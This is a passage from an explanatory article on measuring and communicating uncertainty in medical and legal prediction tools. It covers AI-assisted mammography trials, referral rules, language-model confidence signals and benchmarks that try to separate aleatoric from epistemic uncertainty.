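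Germany has tried a more cautious version in routine breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 57% of exams as normal and flagged 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged a flagged exam harmless, an alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists still read every exam and chose each time whether to use the software. The study wasn't randomised, so some differences between the exams read with and without the software may remain, even though the team adjusted for them.

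Sweden's MASAI trial randomised 105,915 women, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. One radiologist read the exams that the software rated low-risk, and two read those it rated high-risk. This sorts exams by risk rather than uncertainty, since an obvious tumour gets two readers even if the software's prediction is nearly certain.

The following results come from RSNA, Eisemann and colleagues and, for MASAI's interim rates, *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. Each pair lists the result for ordinary double reading first.

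| | What sorted the exams | Human reading | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch simulation | Entropy of the average probability | 38% fewer exams | 6.7 → 6.6 | 23.9 → 23.6 |
| PRAIM | Software's rating as normal or suspicious | Every exam still read | 5.7 → 6.7 | 38.3 → 37.4 |
| MASAI, interim | Risk score | 44% fewer readings | 5.1 → 6.1 | 20 → 22 |

MASAI also followed women for two years to count *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This is the best evidence that sorting exams can save work without missing more cancers, but a radiologist still saw every mammogram.

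The evidence for leaving exams unread is weaker. Eisemann and colleagues calculated the results PRAIM would have had if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower, but screening would have missed the 20 cancers, out of 1,679 in the AI group, that radiologists found in these exams. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which reports the GEMINI study, models options that keep at least one human reader. One would reduce the workload by 44% but miss one cancer that routine screening had found, while another would reduce it by 37% and miss none.

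A rule that refers uncertain cases cannot catch errors the software makes with confidence. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70% of Norwegian exams that the software rated most clearly normal. Those exams included only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 34.5% of the interval cancers. Radiologists had not found the interval cancers at screening either, and some tumours may not have been visible yet, so a referral might not have helped.

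*TRUST* (2026) offers a partial safeguard, a statistical upper limit on the cancer rate among exams that software dismisses. If follow-up found no cancer in 3,000 dismissed exams, for example, the rate would be below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Even if the limit holds for all dismissed exams together, the rate could be higher in one group of women.

A larger trial is under way in England, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that the software will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

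### What a second reader can add

A referral helps only if the next person has, or can get, information that the model lacks. Finding out which of the three risks is right is worth 0.20 units for Ben and nothing for Anna. If consulting a specialist who knows the answer costs 0.1 units, the hospital should refer Ben and not Anna. If it costs 0.3 units, the hospital should refer neither, although Chow's rule with a perfect reviewer would refer both. For Anna, the hospital should order the blood test instead of seeking a second opinion on the same record.

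Bakumenko and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat epistemic uncertainty as a reason for a model to abstain, and aleatoric uncertainty as a reason to tell doctors that a case is ambiguous and needs further evaluation. Krstajic and colleagues call the two situations "don't know" and "50:50", and their data show that referring cases just because their predicted probability is near 50% can pick the wrong ones. They refitted a model many times, leaving out one training record each time. One drug had a predicted probability of 70%, but the refitted models' predictions ranged from 42% to 75%. Another had a predicted probability of 60%, with a range from 54% to 67%. A rule that refers predictions between 35% and 65% would refer only the second drug, while a rule that refers cases where the models disagree about the likelier answer would refer only the first.

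The entropy used to sort the Dutch mammograms measures total uncertainty, which is the same for Anna and Ben, so it can't separate these situations either. This matters less for mammograms than for many other predictions, because a tumour is either there or not when the radiologist looks, and an ultrasound or a biopsy can usually settle the question if the image is ambiguous. No test can settle whether someone will be back in hospital or under arrest within a year.

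### The mix of cases left for experts

If software takes the easy cases, the remaining work may be harder and more tiring than reading the full mix. How much the mix changes depends on which cases the software takes. In the Dutch study, it decided many clear cancers as well as clear normals, so cancer was about as common in the exams it referred (8.6 per 1,000) as in those it decided (9.8). Judging by PRAIM's figures, the mix would change more if radiologists stopped reading exams tagged as normal. Among the other exams in the AI group, about 15.7 per 1,000 showed cancer, compared with 6.4 in the whole group.

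Reading time would also fall by less than the number of exams. PRAIM's radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each exam tagged as normal and 67 seconds on each of the others. Removing the tagged exams would have cut the number of exams in the AI group by 59%, but reading time by only about 46%. The Dutch study didn't measure reading time.

Referral doesn't completely spare experts from interpreting uncertainty either. A radiologist who knows that the software handles the clear cases will realise that its predictions were uncertain for every exam on her list. She might look more carefully, or recall more women to be safe. Simulations with old readings can't show how she would respond, so MASAI's results from radiologists at work are more informative than the Dutch figures or CoDoC's.

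### Who gets referred

Some groups of patients are more likely to be referred than others. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain score. CoDoC referred more women over 70 than younger women, although it wasn't given their ages. The diagnostic model raised many more false alarms than human readers among women over 70, and CoDoC recovered much of the lost accuracy by referring more of them. Referred women would get the same reading as before, so they would lose little unless a shortage of radiologists made them wait longer for results than everyone else.

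People the model confidently misjudges are worse off, because it never refers them. Suppose a model is wrong about 40 of 100 people in a small group, and 30 of these errors are confident ones. If it refers the 40 people it is least confident about, including the other 10 it is wrong about, it will be wrong about 30 of the remaining 60. The error rate among those not referred is then 50%, up from 40% for the whole group, even if referral lowers the rate for the whole population. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real datasets in 2020. A hospital should check the errors among unreferred patients separately for each group, as well as counting who gets referred.

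### Referral in court

The argument for referring uncertain cases mostly does not apply in court. A judge has to rule on every defendant, and COMPAS and the PSA are only advisory, so there is no automatic decision to withhold and no workload to save. When a risk tool abstains, the judge decides the same case without a score.

Withholding an uncertain score helps only if the judge does better without it, which depends on how judges use scores as well as on how uncertain the scores are. A 60% based on few similar defendants might still be more accurate than the judge's own impression, or it might make that impression seem better supported than it is. The choice of rule also matters more than in screening. Chow's zone from 30% to 70% would exclude the scores of many defendants, since rearrest rates in that range are common. Both groups in the brain-imaging study, at 31% and 52%, would fall inside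 it. A rule based on epistemic uncertainty would withhold the score only when there was little evidence about a defendant, but the court would need the supplier's help to apply it.

A missing score can also influence a decision. A judge who knows why the software left it out may see the defendant as unpredictable and order detention, just as a cautious judge might after seeing a wide interval. A court could instruct judges to draw no conclusion from the missing score, but it would be hard to check whether they obeyed.

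In court, the closest equivalent of hybrid mammogram reading would be to release low-risk defendants automatically and send the others to a judge. But a recall made by software alone would correspond to a detention order that no judge had considered, which few people would accept.

Abstention could be more useful if it triggered further inquiry, such as a fuller report from a probation officer or an interview with the parole board. This works only when the inquiry can produce new facts, as Anna's blood test would. In breast screening, a referral mainly takes radiologists' time, but a defendant at a bail hearing who has to wait for a fuller assessment may spend the wait in jail. Anyone applying Chow's rule there should count those days against referral.

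## The view that numbers miss what professionals need to know

A calibrated risk, a range around it and a rule for referring patients all deal with how likely something is. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Quantification* that some of the most important doubts in professional work aren't about likelihood. Their co-author Umang Bhatt led the 2020 paper that treated uncertainty estimates as a form of transparency, so the argument doesn't come only from people who distrust such estimates.

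Delacroix and colleagues give the example of a patient who visits a doctor often with vague, changing complaints, which might be a sign of abuse at home. A diagnostic program could compare the possible illnesses and give, say, an 80% probability of irritable bowel syndrome. Even if that figure is calibrated, it doesn't help the doctor decide how to read physical symptoms that may come from trauma, whether to ask about the patient's partner when asking could put her in danger, or what to write in her record. A high figure can also make the case look settled. Delacroix and colleagues warn that doctors who focus only on what a program can quantify may gradually lose the ability to notice the rest.

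The paper contrasts epistemic uncertainty with *hermeneutic uncertainty*, which exists when people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. This includes *ethical uncertainty*, which arises because human values are unfinished. The paper's worked examples come from medicine and teaching, but Flynn's (2025) summary of it includes judges among the professions concerned. When a defendant says little at a sentencing hearing, one judge may see a lack of remorse and another may see respect. How much remorse should affect the sentence is a further, ethical question.

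Numbers can still help with part of the abuse example. The partner either is or isn't violent, and researchers could estimate how many patients with this pattern of visits have a violent partner. If the answer were 15%, a decision analyst would set a threshold for asking about abuse by weighing the harm of missing it against the harm of a badly timed question. But somebody has to choose those weights, and doctors may reasonably disagree about them. A doctor told only the 15% figure wouldn't learn about that disagreement. The argument is therefore stronger when applied to what the doctor should do than to whether abuse is happening.

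### Prompts written by the profession

Delacroix and colleagues would have the program prompt the doctor to look further instead of showing a score. It might suggest that, given the pattern of visits, the doctor consider the family as well as the symptoms and give the patient more time to talk. In teaching, a "contestability indicator" would show which comments on an essay involve disputed cultural interpretations and which concern technical faults in the writing.

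The paper proposes that professional communities, rather than software designers, decide what such messages say. In a hospital, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would agree on which patterns should trigger the message about abuse and how to word it, and would keep revising both. This goes further than letting each doctor adjust the settings, because the group could also create new categories of uncertainty. The paper calls the process *participatory refinement* and says that it takes time, which organisations usually buy AI systems to save. It reports no trial, so it is unclear whether such groups could agree or whether doctors would act on their messages.

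### Three signals from a language model

QRISK3 produces one number for one question. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes free text, and a single reply about a patient may contain a diagnosis, the reasons for it and a dose, each with its own chance of being wrong. A wrong reply can read as smoothly as a correct one. But a language model can also put uncertainty into words, which makes it easier to produce messages like those Delacroix and colleagues propose. Researchers have three main ways of estimating whether the model's answers are correct.

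The first uses *token probabilities*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability it gives each possible next token measures how strongly it favours that token after the text so far. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 or earlier on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. When one of GPT-4o's right answers was paired with one of its wrong answers, the right one had the higher token probability 87% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For the weakest models, the figure was about 70%. When the models rated their own confidence from 0 to 100, the figures were 51% to 70%.

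An exam answer is a single letter, but a diagnosis in free text may take several tokens. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, describe a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The first, "Ant", was a doubtful choice, but after it the others were almost inevitable, so the average probability was 75%. If the first token had a probability of 10% and the other four had 92% each, the average would be 76%, although the model would write the whole phrase only 7% of the time. Even that 7% is the probability of a phrase and not of a disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) put the point in the subtitle of a paper on diagnosis: "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". (A pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before the test result arrives.)

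Another approach measures how stable a model's answer is by asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 cases in which American appeal judges had disagreed about who should win, and asked each of three 2024 models about each case 20 times.

| Model | Cases in which its answer changed | Answers that matched the court's |
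|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times in almost nine out of ten cases, but it matched the court only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Its consistency also would not have shown a user that every case had divided the judges. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis, because the models had weighed the arguments differently. Repeating the question can therefore reveal the interpretive doubt that Delacroix and colleagues describe, but in this test it often did not.

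Agreement among a model's repeated answers can mislead in medicine too. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever, which could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common in its training data. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that confidence based on agreement was too high even for the best models it tested, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

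The simplest signal is *stated confidence*, the figure or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 2,000 medical exam questions. The expected calibration error was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 for GPT-4o. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 4 points for questions about skin to 14 for social and preventive medicine. As with risk models, a small calibration error doesn't mean that a language model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

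Studies of whether a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones are less encouraging. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available reasoning models on questions from several fields, with law the largest group. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 60% of the time. The best method tested, a separate program that reads the model's reasoning, reached 67%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

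*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 scenarios from Indian contract law. Some answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. This happened in 4 scenarios for ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, 9 for Perplexity and 19 for Meta AI. The instructions told each chatbot to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised its stated confidence. They also left little room to say that the law was unsettled, which was the best response to some scenarios.

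None of the three signals is best everywhere. Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1. They found that stated confidence was best at separating right from wrong diagnoses when the information came from conversations between doctors and patients, but did poorly on exam cases, where agreement did best. A hospital that relied on exam results could therefore choose the wrong method for its consultations.

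### When the system can ask a question

Ren and colleagues think that existing methods work poorly in consultations partly because they ignore missing information. A diagnosis can fit everything the patient has said and still be little better than a guess. Their method, MedConf, looks up the usual symptoms of the proposed disease and has the model check which the patient has reported, which contradict the patient's account and which nobody has mentioned. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gives appendicitis a confidence of only 30 out of 100, because decisive symptoms are missing. The doctor can also use the list of missing symptoms to decide what to ask next. MedConf outperformed the other methods on all three of the team's datasets.

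Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the ability to ask questions undermines the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot how long her client has to appeal. The limit is 14 days in criminal cases and 30 days in civil ones, and she hasn't said which kind of case it is. If both are equally likely, the probability of each answer is an average over what she might mean:

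P(14 days) = P(criminal) × 1 + P(civil) × 0 = 0.5.

The chatbot can state both rules correctly but has one full bit of uncertainty about which one applies. This uncertainty looks aleatoric because more training data would not remove it, but it also looks epistemic because one question to the lawyer would. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on an older argument from engineering that the label depends on when the person or system stops asking questions. In a conversation, every message can add to the recorded facts.

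They also show that researchers define the terms in conflicting ways. Suppose two versions of a model remain plausible, and one gives a patient a risk of 0% and the other 100%. The entropy method puts the epistemic uncertainty at one bit, the highest possible value. Another school measures it by how many versions remain plausible, and would call it close to zero because only two are left. They add benchmark evidence that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty tend to rise and fall together.

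Kirchhof and colleagues propose three lines of research instead. *Underspecification uncertainty* arises when the user leaves out a fact, as with the lawyer, or doesn't specify the task. A doctor who pastes in a patient's notes, for example, might want a diagnosis or a referral letter. *Interactive learning* means choosing follow-up questions that reduce this uncertainty without asking so many that the user gives up. The value of information applies here, since a question is worth asking only if the user can answer it and the answer could change the advice. *Output uncertainty* is the uncertainty that remains when the system replies. Kirchhof and colleagues want the reply to include the competing possibilities, the reason the system can't choose between them and the information that would settle the matter.

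The argument is weaker for tools such as QRISK3 and the PSA, which use the same list of predictors for everyone and have no follow-up questions. For these tools, the difference between Anna and Ben is still well defined once somebody has chosen a measure. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the two terms remain useful, particularly in training models, and that numbers are better when another program uses the output, for example to decide when to abstain.

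### Marking doubt within an answer

If some parts of an answer are more uncertain than others, a display could mark each part separately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether this makes people more careful in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 Americans without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

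The researchers randomly divided them into four equal groups. One saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The last saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for less certain words.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct |
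|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. Scoring each step made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for the group that saw no marking, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

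The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The shading came from token probabilities and the other scores from stated confidence, and only one display used a diagram. It is therefore hard to say how much of the effect was due to detail alone. Doctors might also respond differently from people without medical training. Still, of the three displays, the diagram comes closest to explaining the model's uncertainty, as Kirchhof and colleagues recommend, and it seems to have replaced outside checking instead of encouraging it. This happened even though the model that wrote the answers also produced the scores, and half of the answers were wrong.

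### The case for keeping numbers

The main objection to expressing doubt in words is that people read the same words differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled that his office had reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A doctor who reads that a tumour is "likely" to be benign could be just as far from what the system's designers intended. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that designers would have to match such words to how people understand them.

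Patients can misunderstand numbers too. Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, report feedback on an online tool that gives couples a percentage chance of having a baby through fertility treatment. Of the 37 patients who responded, 24% said they didn't understand what their results meant. The few health professionals who responded all found the results clearly presented, so the feedback supports adding words for patients more than removing numbers for doctors.

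The other objection is that nobody can check an unquantified doubt against outcomes. If a program gives each of 500 patients a 20% chance of being abused, researchers can test that figure with careful follow-up, but no result could prove the program wrong if it just told the patients' doctors to consider family dynamics. Researchers can test hedged language by turning it back into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) converts a model's hedging phrases into confidence scores and compares them with how often its answers are correct.

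A hospital could also test the message about abuse by counting how often it appears, how often doctors then ask the patient about abuse, and how many of those patients disclose it. The hospital could use those counts to judge whether the trigger was too broad or too narrow, but not to decide whether a doctor should write a suspicion in a record that the patient's partner might see.

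## Whether the estimates can be trusted and told apart

Showing doctors a model's uncertainty, or referring patients because of it, makes sense only if the software can measure it. Suppose a hospital screen shows a bar beside each patient's risk, and the bar's length is labelled "the model's ignorance". The label is accurate only if the length reflects everything the model may have wrong and excludes uncertainty due to chance. The bar should also be longer for patients unlike those in the training data.

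### How much doubt the estimates leave out

The ovarian cancer study by Barreñada and colleagues gives the clearest measure of what such a bar could leave out. Their models used six predictors, including age, the size of the tumour and a blood marker called CA125. They combined 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining the measurements and filling in missing values, and 3 hospitals that could supply the training patients, for a total of 594 combinations. They trained a model for each combination on each of 100 random samples, which produced 59,400 risk estimates for each of the 100 test patients.

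The 100 samples show estimation uncertainty, the 33 model-building methods show model uncertainty, and the measurements and hospitals show applicability uncertainty. The table gives the average width, in percentage points, of the middle 95% of a patient's estimates.

| What varied | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 22 | 4 |
| Way of building the model | 22 | 18 |
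| Measurements and missing values | 11 | 9 |
| Hospital | 15 | 11 |
| Everything | 46 | 39 |

The first, third and fourth rows are for logistic regression. Training on more patients nearly eliminated the first kind of doubt but barely reduced the others. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for these tumours. Among models trained on 10,000 patients, an average of 1% disagreed with the majority about whether a patient was above or below this threshold when only the sample varied, compared with 11% when everything varied. The maximum possible disagreement is 50%.

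Average accuracy did not reveal this. Given one malignant and one benign tumour, the models assigned the malignant one the higher risk 93% of the time on average, both when only the sample varied and when everything did. But individual models all scored 92% or 93% when only the sample varied, and ranged from 83% to 98% when everything did. Some of the 39 points therefore come from models that a careful hospital would have rejected, and some of the building methods are known to be poor, such as reducing a measurement to "high" or "low". On the other hand, every model used the same six predictors, and the team thinks the study probably understates the full uncertainty.

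Most intervals on a doctor's screen would come from the bootstrap or a similar method, which covers only sampling uncertainty. A screen might show a woman's risk as 12%, with a range from 10% to 14%. If the threshold for surgery is 10%, that range seems to settle the case for operating, but another competent team might have built a model that gave her a risk of 5% or 35%. An accurate label for the range would be "uncertainty from the size of the training sample".

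An estimate can also miss the model's own mistakes. This is hard to check on real patients because nobody knows how ignorant the model really is about them. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, got around this by taking the predictors from 13 real datasets and generating the outcomes themselves. Since they knew the process that produced the outcomes, they could calculate how much the training data left open. When they measure errors by their squares, the correct epistemic uncertainty is

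variance of the plausible truths + (model's prediction − average of the plausible truths)².

If the data are consistent with Ben's risk being 20%, 70% or 90%, the first term is 0.087. A model that predicts 60% adds nothing to it, because 60% is the average of the three risks. A model that predicts 20% adds 0.4², or 0.16, which brings the total to 0.247.

The team tested 17 methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method puts cases in the same order as the truth and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the first term more closely than the total, so the methods were better at detecting thin data than a wrong model. The benchmark covers predictions of quantities, so the scores for yes-or-no risks might differ, but a bar based on the spread between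 versions would have the same weakness.

### Whether the two estimates measure different things

A screen could show two bars, one for chance and one for ignorance. The result that cast the most doubt on such displays came from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. A second decomposition gave similar results. If the two bars move together this closely, they would seldom help a doctor distinguish a patient like Ben, whose uncertainty is unusually epistemic, from one like Anna.

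Some correlation is expected, because the two kinds of uncertainty can occur together. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a shortage of training examples adds to the uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 for one pair of estimates, the entropy of an ordinary network and a measure of distance from the training data, so separation is possible when the two numbers come from different sources. However, the distance measure had been tuned on the same kinds of image damage used to test it, and it lost its lead when the damage was more severe.

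The problem looks smaller on the benchmark with known answers. Wizgall and colleagues found that the true aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the plausible truths had an average correlation of 0.42. The correlation between an ensemble's two estimates was 0.36. For one tree-based method it was 1.00, so its second bar would have added nothing to the first. But a method can have the right amount of correlation and still rank patients in the wrong order.

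A better test is whether each estimate stays the same when only the other kind of uncertainty changes. If someone corrupts some of the training labels at random, outcomes become noisier, so the aleatoric estimate should rise but the epistemic one should not change. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, call this property *orthogonality* and argue that many methods lack it. When they trained an ensemble from scratch on ImageNet, its epistemic estimate passed the test but its aleatoric estimate failed. So the bar for ignorance might be sound while the bar for chance also includes some of the model's ignorance.

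Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, ran the label test on networks trained in two ways. When they trained the whole network to represent uncertainty, the epistemic estimate changed by less than half a percent when the aleatoric estimate rose by 10%. When they froze a network that others had trained and added an uncertainty-aware last layer, the epistemic estimate changed by 7% to 20%. The frozen features had never been trained to carry information about uncertainty. They suggest that the high correlations of 2024 partly reflect how the networks were trained.

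This matters to hospitals that buy a finished model. Among post-hoc methods, those that change only the last layer seem most vulnerable, and their error bars might lengthen simply because a disease is unpredictable. But Toure and Stephens did not test the Laplace approximation, and their frozen networks were built for photographs. In Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark, which uses tables of numbers like most clinical records, the Laplace estimates were no more correlated with each other than the true values were.

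### Why measured ignorance can shrink while real ignorance remains

Most epistemic estimates measure disagreement between versions of a model, so they fall whenever the versions agree, even if the data don't justify the agreement. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, review evidence that larger networks disagree less even when training data are scarce. One explanation, from Kirsch (2025), is that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Suppose that small networks' estimates for Ben have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If each large network in effect averages 25 independent small ones, the standard deviation between large networks is 20 / √25, or 4 points. Ben's error bar is then four-fifths shorter even though the hospital has no more records of patients like him.

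Christensen and colleagues add a second cause, which is arithmetic. A hospital can run only a limited number of versions, and this restricts the values that the two parts of the entropy can take. If a patient's average predicted risk is 2%, the total entropy is 0.141 bits. With five networks, the epistemic part is largest when four predict 0% and the fifth predicts 10%. The average entropy is then one-fifth of the entropy at 10%, or 0.094 bits, which leaves only 0.048 bits for the epistemic part.

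| Networks | Lowest possible aleatoric part (bits) | Highest possible epistemic part (bits) | Highest epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.048 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.069 | 49% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.141 | 100% |

So with the usual five networks, a screen would always attribute most of this patient's uncertainty to chance, even if the networks had learned almost nothing about people like her. The restriction applies when the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits for N networks, so it affects confident predictions most. The team proved this for yes-or-no outcomes and has a conjecture, supported by simulations, for outcomes with more categories.

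In tests on the same small photographs, the epistemic share fell to about 20% as the networks grew from 4 million weights to 41 million. Part of the fall in uncertainty may be genuine, because the larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting types of object that were not in their training data. But the aleatoric estimate was often better than the epistemic one at detecting those objects, even though the epistemic estimate is meant for that task. Using more networks raised the epistemic share and improved detection, but required more computing. A supplier that replaces its model with a larger one should therefore not present shorter bars as proof that the new model has learned more.

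### Designs that keep the two apart

Some researchers train a separate output for each kind of uncertainty instead of trying to split one set of predictions. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) motivate this approach with an impossibility result by Tomov and colleagues. Different mixtures of ignorance and ambiguity can lead to the same best prediction, so no formula that uses only the prediction can recover the mixture. The two rashes with identical probabilities, described earlier, are an example.

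In one design, one part of the network learns to predict the size of the model's errors, and another learns to predict how much human labellers disagree about a text. The two parts share no adjustable weights. On five collections of text, the correlation between the two estimates was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Some of this improvement came from a direct penalty on correlation during training. Without the penalty, the correlation on one collection was between 0.12 and 0.23.

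The paper warns that epistemic and aleatoric estimates may be uncorrelated with each other and still be meaningless. Its method reduced the correlation between the two by more than it improved their match with what they are meant to measure. The new epistemic estimate's correlation with actual errors was only 0.07 or 0.08 higher than an ensemble's. The aleatoric estimate improved more. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier version of the idea, which measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between several small prediction heads and also learns aleatoric uncertainty from labellers. For restaurant reviews, one of its models' aleatoric estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the labellers' uncertainty, compared with 0.35 for an ensemble. For a collection labelled with 28 emotions,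 the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.11.

Medicine could use this approach where several experts have read the same scan. But the second bar would show how much those experts disagree, and radiologists can agree on a wrong answer. For a prediction about the future, the network would have no disagreement to learn from, because each person's record, like Ben's, will contain only one outcome.

### Whether the estimates warn of unfamiliar patients

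A less ambitious use of the ignorance bar is to warn that a patient is unlike those in the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how well different uncertainty methods work under this kind of distribution shift. *Trust Issues* (2020) concluded that uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tables of medical data. The methods have changed since then, so newer clinical tests are a better guide.

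The prostate cancer study by Blattmann and colleagues is the most instructive, because its three models would have looked much the same to a buyer. The team used the records of 7,664 men, 536 of whom died of the disease within 13 years. All three models were well calibrated, with an average gap of about one percentage point between predicted and observed risk. A model should predict worse for the men it rates as more uncertain, but when the team sorted the men by epistemic uncertainty, only the distance-aware model did so. The ensemble and the Bayesian network predicted better for the men they rated as more uncertain.

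The ensemble had 500 networks, and the team measured disagreement between logits rather than entropy, so the arithmetic limit described above cannot be the cause. Their explanation is that near 0% or 100%, a large change in the logit hardly changes the probability, so training constrains the logit only weakly. They estimate that the variance of the logit is roughly proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a risk of 50% and 51 at a risk of 2%. The networks therefore disagree most about the logits of men whose outcomes are easiest to predict.

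Sorting by accuracy is an imperfect test because the outcome for a man at very low risk is easy to predict even if the data include few men like him. So the team created artificial data in which the density of the records and the noise in the outcomes varied independently. The distance-aware model's uncertainty estimates rose where records were sparse and did not change with the noise. The other two models' estimates depended strongly on the noise and only weakly on the density.

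Blattmann and colleagues suggest showing the epistemic score beside the risk, perhaps as a traffic light. With the ensemble, that light could be red for men with clear, well-supported predictions and green for some men about whom the model had little relevant training data. Checking overall calibration wouldn't reveal this fault, so the team wants regulators to require tests of uncertainty for individual patients. The study covers only one disease, though, and it trained and tested the model on men from the same trial, not on patients from elsewhere.

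Toure and Stephens trained a model to predict death among adults in intensive care, then tested it on newborns. When they compared one newborn with one adult, the standard epistemic measure was higher for the newborn 80% of the time, and a refined version that gives more weight to unlikely outcomes was higher 82% of the time. Using the model's ordinary confidence to tell the two apart worked 69% of the time. The epistemic measures are clearly better, but this was an easy test, because checking the patient's age would have worked every time. Since the standard measure failed to rate the newborn higher in one pair in five, a doctor can't treat a short uncertainty bar as evidence that the model was trained on similar patients.

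Subtler differences are harder to detect. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could pick out reds. With all the wines included, the best methods gave the red the higher uncertainty in 98% of red-white pairs. The team then kept only reds and whites that were equally far from the training data, which left reds with ordinary measurements in unusual combinations. The same methods fell to 57% or less, close to chance, while the ensemble rose from sixth place to first with 67%. The measurements still contained enough information to separate the colours, because a program trained on examples of both told them apart in 95% of pairs.

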